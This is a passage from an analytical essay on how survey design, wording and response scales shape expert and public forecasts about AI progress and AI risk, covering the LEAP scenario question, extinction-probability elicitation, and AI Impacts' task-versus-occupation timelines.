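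### Comparison with forecasters

Saeri and colleagues list several reasons why their experts' estimates might be too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. People who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. In long-range forecasting research, specialists have often given much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with an excellent record on ordinary forecasting questions.

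In the forecasting tournaments that the researchers cite, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly than the survey did, for example as 800 million deaths instead of 1 million, and the survey also counted financial and political disasters. No one can say how much of the difference in estimates comes from the definitions and how much from the people who gave them.

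The researchers also compared their results with those of forecasting platforms, citing a Metaculus question about AI causing a thousand deaths or a $200 billion loss, and concluded that the estimates agreed to within an order of magnitude. This is a weak check, since 10% is within an order of magnitude of 1%, and true figures only a few points lower could change whether 18 risks pass a 10% threshold. The case for precautions is less sensitive to such errors, because a 1% chance of a million deaths would presumably be intolerable too.

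### A missing experiment

No published study seems to have randomly assigned AI experts to either rate a list of risks or choose among them. The two questions in the Delphi study differed in respondents and subject as well as format, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two orders comes from the format.

Most of the experts answered both questions, so the researchers could use the existing answers to check whether each expert picked the risks they had rated most severe, looking only at risks that expert had rated. If they usually did, the difference between the two orders would mostly come from who rated which risks. If they didn't, the experts probably meant something other than severity by "concern", or the rubric left out harms they care about. A similar check could test the salience explanation. Overreliance had 111 raters, and if the experts who did not rate it were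 much more likely to pick it than those who did, its prominence would be the likelier cause.

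## Can a choice among AI scenarios be read as a probability?

A survey can also ask experts to choose among whole futures instead of single risks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, did this in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues published the first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* in November 2025. They reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would most closely match a scenario called "rapid".

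The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030, not how likely they thought the rapid scenario was. The institute corrected the wording after criticism online. The 23% equals the average expert's own probability only under special assumptions about how the panel will vote.

### Three futures for 2030

The question came with about three pages of description. This table shortens it.

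| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | Does half of the jobs that take a person 8 hours | Does almost all jobs of up to 5 days | Beats every human freelancer |
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student but rarely solves difficult problems | Makes fast but incremental advances with human assistants | Cuts years of work to days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would accept | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
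| Self-driving cars | Can't yet go everywhere a human driver can | Can go everywhere a human driver can | Can also go off-road and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with some help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's salary. Murphy and colleagues told respondents that progress might be slow in some areas and fast in others, and asked them to judge by which scenario matched best overall.

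In December 2030 the institute plans to ask the panel which scenario best matches progress by then. The 2025 question asked respondents to predict the result of that vote. On average, the experts predicted 28% for "slow" and 23% for "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate". Superforecasters predicted 14% for "rapid", and members of the public predicted 26%.

The public's answer is odd because the public expected less progress than the experts did on most of the survey's other questions. One possible reason is that unsure people leaned toward equal shares, which would be 33% each on a list of three. Another is that many people misunderstood the question.

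### Will progress be rapid, or will the panel say so?

Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 80% or 90%, and the 55% alone isn't enough to work it out.

A blogger who uses the name titotal developed the argument. titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, separated three questions that are easy to confuse:

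- Will progress be rapid?
- Will "rapid" be the panel's most common answer?
- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks that the panel would say "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really were rapid, and 20% of the time if it weren't. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

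So an expert who believes rapid progress has a 23% chance should answer 36% when asked how likely the panel is to choose "rapid". There would be a gap even if the panel didn't lean toward "rapid". If the panel is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the expert should answer 28%, because when rapid progress is unlikely, the panel has more chances to choose "rapid" wrongly than to miss it.

The survey asked for the share. Suppose the panel has 57 members, and the same expert expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. There is a 23% chance of 49 votes and a 77% chance of 13, so the average is about 21 votes, or 37% of the panel. The median is 13 votes, or 23%. (The post gives 20 and 11 votes, but these figures follow from its assumptions.)

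The median share matches the expert's 23% belief only by coincidence. An expert who put the chance of rapid progress at 5% or 45% would have the same median, since 13 votes would still be the more likely outcome.

The average share does depend on the belief, so we can work backward from it, but only by assuming how the panel will vote. If *s* is the average share an expert expects, *a* the share that would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and *b* the share that would choose it otherwise, then

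belief = (s − b) / (a − b)

The table applies this to an answer of 23%.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Belief implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% (49 of 57) | 23% (13 of 57) | Under 1% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The original wording was right in the case shown in the first row. In the third row, an expert could answer 23% while thinking rapid progress almost impossible, because about that many panelists would choose "rapid" anyway. An average share can be read as the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid", which is different from the probability of rapid progress itself.

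### What the scoring rewards

The best answer to the share question depends on how the institute scores it. Murphy and colleagues use proper scoring rules, under which people get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For a yes-or-no event, they use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If someone believes *p* and reports *r*, the expected score is

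p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

which is lowest when r = p. A person who believes 23% expects a score of 0.177 by reporting 23%, 0.194 by reporting 10%, and 0.206 by reporting 40%.

If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.35 by reporting 23% and only 0.23 by reporting 0%. Anyone who thought an event less likely than not would expect the lowest penalty by calling it impossible.

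For a quantity such as a share, squared error rewards reporting the average, while absolute error rewards reporting the median. The LEAP report lists squared error for single estimates of a quantity, and titotal found that it applied to the scenario question. The expert in the example should therefore answer 37%. Answering 23%, the chance they give to rapid progress, would score worse on average.

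Bouchard used a volcano to show how strange the best answer to a question about expert shares can seem. Suppose a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted again. The true figure will almost certainly be near 0% or near 100%. Someone who sees a 51% chance of an eruption may want to answer 100%, the likelier of the two, and scoring by absolute error would reward that. Under squared error, the best answer is 51%, even though that person is sure the true figure will be something else. This answer matches the probability of an eruption because volcanologists would nearly all agree on whether one had happened. Answers about AI progress can't be read this way because experts may look at the same systems in 2030 and disagree.

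Few respondents are likely to have worked through this. The survey took experts a median of 44 minutes, and the scenario question was one of several. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, wrote under Bouchard's post that he had misread it as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. The institute also dropped another question, about AI in schools, because respondents had interpreted it in opposite ways. The report itself described the scenario question inconsistently. The survey asked about shares, as titotal noted, but a footnote described a question about the panel's verdict, and the main text presented the answers as chances of rapid progress.

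The institute changed the main text to describe the result as the average expert's estimate of the percentage of panelists who would say "rapid". The new wording matches the question on the form, but we still don't know how many people answered it.

### Why the institute asked about votes

The institute wanted a question it could score, because LEAP is partly meant to identify accurate forecasters and awards prizes for accuracy. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but a count of votes gives a definite answer to score forecasts against.

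Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also told titotal that a panel deserves more trust than any one member. He imagined a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say still produces a useful forecast, and the institute can reward him for accuracy.

That works if we want to know about the panel. But titotal replied that a single number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of his colleagues. Someone may answer 50% because they expect an accurate panel and a 50% chance of rapid progress, or because they think the panelists will choose at random.

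Scoring by future opinion also rewards agreement with the panel even when the panel is wrong. An expert who correctly foresees rapid progress, but expects colleagues to deny it, scores best by predicting few votes for "rapid". The panel may also change. In the question, the panel was 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but among the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 22% were computer scientists and 20% were economists. The institute promised to recruit a similar panel if the membership shifted a lot. It found few differences between the professions' forecasts, so the mix may not matter much, but people still answering monthly surveys after five years could differ in other ways from those who quit.

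Asking people about others' answers can make them more candid, as a commenter on titotal's post noted, because they don't have to present an embarrassing opinion as their own.

The institute could have asked for both the experts' opinions and predictions it could score. titotal suggested asking experts directly for the chance of each scenario, the chance that each will be the panel's most common answer, and the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. The first answer gives the expert's opinion but can't be scored, while the institute could score the other two. The same survey already included one unscored question, about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies, which the institute said it would never resolve because the answer is subjective.

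Karger also objected that the mistake had little effect on the report, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the error didn't undermine the rest of the report but considered the question important, since only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general.

### Nothing below "slow"

Bouchard originally complained about the options, which included no scenario in which AI barely improves. An expert who expected stagnation therefore had to predict votes for "slow", which describes robots that can load dishwashers. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032 when Bouchard checked in December 2025, although that question has stricter conditions. If the lowest option is ambitious, it may also lead people to think of large advances as normal.

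In one place in the published summary, Murphy and colleagues described the "slow" scenario as a plateau near current abilities, with few improvements. The scenario that respondents read included new abilities, so a reader of the summary would mistake the 28% for support for stagnation.

Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied on the forum that "best match" covers slower futures too. Using only a few scenarios keeps the survey short, and longer surveys produce worse answers. The institute had tried a version with a section on current abilities but didn't use it, partly for that reason. Murphy also pointed to other questions that let people express very low expectations, such as the one comparing AI with past technologies, and noted that some people thought the "slow" scenario had already happened.

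Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the answers were reassuring, because experts who considered "slow" a high bar would have expected more than 28% of the panel to choose it. Bouchard answered that no single result could settle this. If "slow" had received 95%, a defender could have said that respondents had seen past the wording. Only a second version of the question, given to a random half of the panel, would show whether the options had shifted the answers. Tereick did agree that an option for progress below all three scenarios might have helped.

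### The slow scenario at the end of 2026

The list was written in 2025 to describe the end of 2030. By December 2026, AI had passed parts of the "slow" scenario with four years to go.

Programming is the easiest to compare. In the scenario, AI does about half of all freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported lengths of up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks with checkable answers. Freelance jobs are often vaguer than test tasks, but 27 hours is more than three times the length in the scenario. The figure was doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would pass the 40 hours of a five-day job in about two months. The "moderate" scenario is harder, because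 it requires success on almost all such jobs instead of half.

Research has also moved beyond the "slow" scenario, in which AI rarely solves difficult problems and breakthroughs come almost entirely from human-run labs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the company's AI model Claude had helped to find. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of these problems by the end of 2027. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also describes AI systems as already surpassing experts in certain domains.

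The other items are harder to check. In the scenario, AI makes a song as good as a major label's and resolves most customer complaints, but the scenario doesn't specify which songs or complaints, so two careful panelists could disagree about whether AI has met these criteria. Physical tasks may take longest. Several respondents expected fast progress in other areas but slower progress in robotics, and one predicted that the "rapid" scenario would fit most domains while robotics would be closer to "moderate".

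The parts of a fixed scenario go out of date at different rates. A panelist voting in 2030 could still choose "slow" if household robots disappoint, even if AI had long surpassed that scenario's descriptions of programming and research. The choice would then depend mainly on how much weight the panelist gives to robots. If AI surpasses all three scenarios, everyone will choose "rapid", whether AI is slightly or far beyond them.

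Keeping the same list lets researchers compare answers over time, but a 28% share for "slow" would not mean the same thing in 2025 and 2027, since AI may have reached more of the scenario in between. The problem is worse if the people who write the options underestimate progress, as forecasters have done before. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, both experts and superforecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve on three standard tests, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY.

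### Later surveys

The institute has since asked for probabilities directly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gave economists and other groups nearly the same three scenarios, but asked each person for their own probability of each one. The average economist put 61.4% on "moderate" or "rapid", which leaves 38.6% for "slow". The LEAP experts had predicted a 28% share for "slow".

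The gap of about 11 points may not be due to the wording alone, because the two surveys also differed in who answered and when. A fair test would give both versions to the same kind of people in the same month. The direct question does at least produce a number that readers can call a probability. But its lowest option was still the "slow" scenario with dishwasher-loading robots, so it didn't resolve Bouchard's complaint about the list.

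LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked again about the panel's future opinion, but this time it asked for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that respondents gave the chance that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They also gave the year in which they expected this, assuming that it happens. The question defined AGI as AI that can outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost.

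The median expert answered 80% and 2050. The 80% is the chance that the panel will say AGI exists. Because that is one definite event, the figure can't be mistaken for a count of votes, as a share can. It could still differ from the chance that AGI does exist.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI will be developed at some point. An expert who gives an 80% chance of AGI ever being developed, and a 50% chance of it by 2050 if so, sees only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The 80% and 2050 figures are separate medians, so the typical expert's combined answer might be a little different. A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 would overstate what they said.

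The same survey asked experts about AI's impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026, using the same scale of past technologies. On average, experts gave a 32% chance in 2025 and a 35% chance in 2026 that AI will at least match a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. This is a cleaner comparison than one between two different questions, because the wording stayed the same and both expected levels come from the same people.

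Murphy said in November 2025 that LEAP was including tests of wording and would publish them. The institute's highlights from the eighth survey don't include one. The scenario question would be a good one to test. The institute could randomly give half the panel the version about votes and half the version about probabilities, and a further split could add a scenario in which AI stays close to its current level.

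## How far do response scales and wording move forecasts about new technology?

Asking people directly for a probability avoids the confusion between votes and chances, but their answer still depends on the response scale. In one survey of the public, the same people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percent and at 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X". Wording also affects experts' forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast year by which machines had an even chance of outperforming people at everything was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations.

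### Five percent or one in 15 million

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters estimated the risks from various threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

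The institute also put the extinction questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a paid survey website. Their median forecasts were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the specialists. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed these results with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

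The researchers went back to the same people with a different version. This one first showed participants about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as 1 in X, after examples | How many times lower |
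|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Partition dependence might double or triple the stated chance of an unlikely event, but the change here, between a 5% and a 1-in-15-million chance of extinction, is a factor of 750,000. In a world of about 8 billion people, the higher figure amounts to 400 million expected deaths and the lower to about 530, so a government weighing the cost of precautions could reach opposite conclusions.

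### What moved the answers?

The second version differed from the first in at least three ways. People wrote their answers in a different form, they had just seen examples, and they were answering for the second time. The survey therefore can't show how much each difference mattered, but there are some clues.

People who answer in percent may think in whole numbers, which would make 1% the smallest chance that comes to mind. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier poll of Americans on extinction from AI by 2100 in which the most common answer was about 1%, which fits this explanation. But the median was around 15%, and a floor at 1% can't explain why half the respondents answered around 15% or higher.

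Perhaps people express "unlikely" as a low number on whatever scale they are given. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that we usually hear percentages about things like elections and "1 in X" about things like lotteries. "Unlikely" might therefore become 5% on one scale and one in several million on the other. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she was optimistic and then answered maybe 15%.

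Survey instructions may not help respondents choose between very small probabilities. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, explains what 0%, 50% and 100% mean and adds that anything under 50% means the event is more likely not to happen. These instructions don't help someone choose between 2% and 0.0002%.

The examples affected some people's answers. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list in a follow-up, several participants chose the lowest number left. Karger wasn't sure whether these people were badly calibrated or just trying to say that the risk is very low.

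Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed the answer to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. Lightning is a close comparison for bee stings, but no event on the list resembles human extinction. Karger also stressed that nobody yet knew whether examples help on average.

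The smaller number is also not necessarily the more sensible one. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute describes two opposite errors. People usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but they greatly overestimate it once asked to think about it. On this account, the percent answers may be too high because the question drew attention to extinction. But small percentages can also be too low. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

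Researchers can test the formats on rare events whose frequencies they know, such as deaths from falling refrigerators. Karger said in 2024 that in such an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, some formats were proving more accurate than others, though only a few hundred people had taken part so far.

### Would experts change their answers as much?

As of Karger's September 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the second version on specialists or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought both groups were probably less affected than the public, because most of the specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

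A critic in the same discussion agreed but replied that the specialists' and superforecasters' answers could be "less affected" and still fall a great deal, since the public's fell by a factor of nearly a million. If the specialists' 3% for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of 1,000, the results would be about 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 260,000, roughly the chance of being killed by lightning.

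Indirect evidence suggests that the public is a poor guide to the other groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant on the 38 tournament questions with known answers by 2025, which is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. But good short-term forecasters in the tournament gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-term risks than bad ones, so we can't use accuracy on ordinary questions to decide which scale to trust for extinction.

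The scale also affects whether two groups seem to converge. During the tournament, the AI specialists' median for extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio between the medians only fell from 12 to about 8. Karger thought the groups hadn't converged much if ratios are what matter, and for very small risks they arguably are.

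### Four wordings of the extinction question

The largest body of evidence on how wording affects experts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, published in January 2024, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, randomly gave respondents different versions of several questions, so differences in answers between versions come from the wording and not from who answered.

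One question came in three versions. The first asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second replaced "future AI advances" with human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third added "within the next 100 years" to the first. The second and third versions each describe a subset of the outcomes in the first, so neither should get a higher probability. But the median was 10% for the second version and 5% for the other two. As with the physicians' forecasts, a more specific description seems to have made the event look more likely. In a separate question, respondents gave a median of 5% to "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)".

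AI Impacts' *FAQ* presents this as a robust finding, and it is robust compared with the public's shift from 5% to 1 in 15 million. But medians move in jumps when people favor round numbers. AI Impacts calculated that the median would still be 5% if an extra 5% or so of unconcerned researchers had taken part, because so many people gave exactly that figure. This clustering can hide a real effect of wording or make a small one double the median.

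All four versions also asked for a percentage, so they don't test the scale. AI Impacts considered whether "5%" might really stand for something like 0.0001% and gave several reasons to doubt it:

- Someone with such a tiny number in mind who felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%.
- Many researchers answered 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers also meant something minuscule.
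- Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures.
- The result for the public had appeared only once, and no one knew whether the answers in the new format were any better.

The first reason rules out rounding, but not the looser habit of saying 5% or 15% to mean "unlikely". The second is convincing for the high answers but weaker for the median. At least half the researchers said 5% or less, so if only their answers were stand-ins for "very unlikely", the median could fall almost to zero without any higher answer changing. The third could reflect worried people thinking more about the subject. The last is the strongest reply, but it will stay unsettled until someone gives experts both formats.

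### Objections to the questions

Other critics objected to the questions' assumptions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions. He complained that some of them told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Researchers who doubt this would therefore see less risk overall than their answers to those questions suggest.

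Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the questions about extinction but regretted it because they didn't specify how extinction would come about. Listing possible mechanisms would also have distorted the answers, since people tend to raise their estimates when a question spells out the ways something can happen.

Headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but the question also covered permanent disempowerment. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of that 5% the researchers who answered assigned to literal extinction, and that it may be a small part. AI Impacts chose the broader wording to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity's control of its future. A separate question about extinction alone would have prevented the misreading.

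Critics also suspected that alarmed researchers were more likely to reply. Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, and that researchers who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that worried activists didn't produce the figure, but it doesn't show how much thought went into it. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis.

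### Tasks or occupations?

AI Impacts also asked some researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The published results gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks, because a machine that can do every task can do every job.

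The two forms differed in more than the words "tasks" and "occupations." Researchers forecasting tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those forecasting occupations had just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, truck driver and AI researcher. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't, though the survey doesn't isolate this effect from the other differences.

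AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. It asked half the researchers for the probability that machines would reach each milestone within a given number of years, and the other half for the number of years until the milestone had a given probability of being reached. Adamczewski (2024) gives the raw medians in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
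|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | |
| Chance within 50 years | | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

Across the survey, researchers gave later forecasts when they were given years and asked for probabilities than when they were given probabilities and asked for years. For tasks, those who named the years reached a 50% chance after 20 years, while those who named the probability gave only 30% for the same date and took 40 years to reach 50%. The same thing happened with individual jobs. The median researcher put the chance of machines replacing retail salespeople by 2043 at 50%, but about 85% of those who had to name the year for a 50% chance said 2043 or earlier.

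Answers given as probabilities also can't exceed 100%, while answers given in years have no upper limit. When researchers were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the average answer was about 784,000, because a few of them wrote enormous numbers. These answers barely affect the median, but the average would suggest that full automation will practically never happen.

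To get their published dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's three answers and averaged the probabilities year by year. For occupations, the average doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski found that most of the researchers are nearly certain of full automation by 2500, but a minority still gives it a low chance by then, which holds the average down.

Adamczewski used the median of the curves instead, and pooled the answers about tasks with those about occupations. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski pooled the answers because readers otherwise choose the date they like. Of the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's citations of the survey, seven reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

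A single headline date makes selective quotation harder, but readers should know that 2073 is an average of contradictory answers. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better way to combine the curves, and acknowledges that a purist might call the experts' opinion undefined or unstable. The 2023 answers are also dated now, and the *FAQ* announced that results from the 2024 round were coming soon.

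### Naming the number or naming the chance

Another experiment tested the same choice on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters often divide a quantity into ranges and give a probability for each. They can instead give quantiles, the values that the quantity has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. AI Impacts' two forms are similar to these, because naming the year for a 50% chance means giving a quantile.

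In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, presented in 2024, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues asked 1,147 people, recruited online, to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the ruble over several surveys, both as quantiles and as probabilities for ranges. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in the quantile scores and 17% in the probability scores.

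Quantiles are better for identifying good forecasters, but this doesn't show that they produce better forecasts. Some of their advantage may come from the scoring, since each format needed its own rule. In simulations, a poor forecaster who put extreme probabilities on an unlikely range could get a perfect score by luck. Some participants who were asked for quantiles gave values that went down when they should have gone up, apparently because they hadn't understood the question. AI researchers would presumably make fewer such mistakes than the public.

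The Forecasting Research Institute used both approaches in its survey of April and May 2026. It asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. It also asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. The record at the time was 1.5 hours.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
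| Longest task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year of the first eight-hour task | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The three groups nearly agree in the first row, but in the second the public's forecast is nine years later than the superforecasters'. The public's two answers also fit together badly. The public expected the length to double in about eight months. At that pace it would pass eight hours before the end of 2027, but the public's forecast was 2037. Some people may expect progress to slow sharply, but a ten-year gap seems more likely to mean that they answered the two questions separately.

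Forecast dates can also depend on conditions that are easy to miss. In the same survey, superforecasters' median year for panelists to agree that artificial general intelligence exists was 2047, which was also the year AI Impacts had published for machines doing every task. But the superforecasters' date, like the experts' 2050, assumes that the panel will agree at some point. Without that assumption, their chance of agreement by 2047 is only about 40%. AI Impacts' date marks a 50% chance, assumes only that science continues undisturbed, and includes physical work.

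## Which design suits which judgment about AI?

The best format depends on how people will use the answers. An agency that can work on only three AI risks needs to know which three. A regulator with a legal limit on acceptable risk needs to know how large each risk is, because a ranking doesn't show whether even the top one exceeds the limit. In their account of the 2026 workshop on AI risk models, Jackson and colleagues similarly say that rough estimates may be good enough for choosing among precautions, but that enforcing a limit may require estimates that err on the high side. They add that the same precaution can do the most good under two models even when their estimates of the expected damage are very different.

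| What the reader needs to know | Format | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to work on first | Choosing a few, or comparing in pairs | As many picks as the budget has places |
| How large a risk is | A separate probability for each risk | Anchor events |
| Which of several exclusive futures will happen | Dividing 100 points | "None of these", and a second version of the list |
| What AI can do now | Judgments on concrete test tasks | A description of the AI system to imagine |

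### Priorities and sizes

Picking a few items or comparing them in pairs suits judgments about priorities, because setting priorities means choosing among items. Picking is quicker when the list is long, but comparing pairs ranks every item, including risks that hardly anyone would pick.

A ranking may also depend less than a rating on the details of the question. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) had eight researchers judge five ways AI might persuade people to weaken their control over it in the next two years. Six said their answers would rise if the period were longer, but only three said their ranking would change. Eight people are too few to prove much, but the result is plausible because extra time makes most risks more likely.

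Judging the size of a risk requires separate probability estimates, because choosing between risks doesn't show how large each one is. Each probability should also have its own scale. For *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (1999), van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues needed about a thousand estimates from two cancer specialists. At first the specialists marked several probabilities on the same line, and they tended to space their marks in a pleasingly even way. People similarly tend toward equal shares when they divide 100%. The researchers then printed a separate scale for each probability, labeled with both numbers and words, and got 150 to 200 estimates an hour.

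The scale put "improbable" at about 15%, but the specialists used it for 5% or less, because cancer doctors rarely call anything impossible. Anchor events avoid this mismatch, since an expert only has to say whether a risk is more likely than an event with a known frequency.

### Futures that exclude one another

Asking experts to divide 100 points among options suits questions where exactly one option will come true, such as which capability will cause the first major AI harm by 2035. The options must include "none by 2035" because an expert who expects no such harm would otherwise have to divide all 100 points among the capabilities.

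The length of the list also affects how many points "none" gets. In the simple model, 70% of an answer reflects the expert's belief and 30% reflects an equal split over the options. An expert who sees a 10% chance of any major harm would then put 31% on harm if the list had four capabilities and "none", but 22% if it had only "some major harm" and "none".

By giving each list to half the panel, an analyst could measure this gap and use it to estimate and correct for the pull toward equal shares. A real panel's answers are noisy, so the correction needs many experts.

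Experts must also be able to agree afterward on which option came true. They may not agree when each scenario combines programming, research and household robots, because AI may match one scenario in programming and another in robotics.

### What AI can do now

Concrete test tasks suit questions about present capability, because all the experts judge the same thing and researchers can check their answers by giving the tasks to an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tried this approach with tasks from its Survey of Adult Skills.

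Baret, Révai and colleagues describe a 2016 pilot of the method, in which computer scientists met for two days and went through the survey's 113 questions. They rated whether AI could answer each question as Yes, No or Maybe, assuming that a team had one year and $1 million to build a system from current techniques. The OECD concluded that AI performed about as well as adults at Level 2 on the survey's scale.

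When the OECD repeated the exercise in 2021 with the same instruction, the experts interpreted the instruction differently. Some judged whether AI could answer these questions, while others treated the questions as samples of a broad skill, which is much harder to achieve. Some also thought $1 million was unrealistic for a commercial project. The OECD revised the method over several studies.

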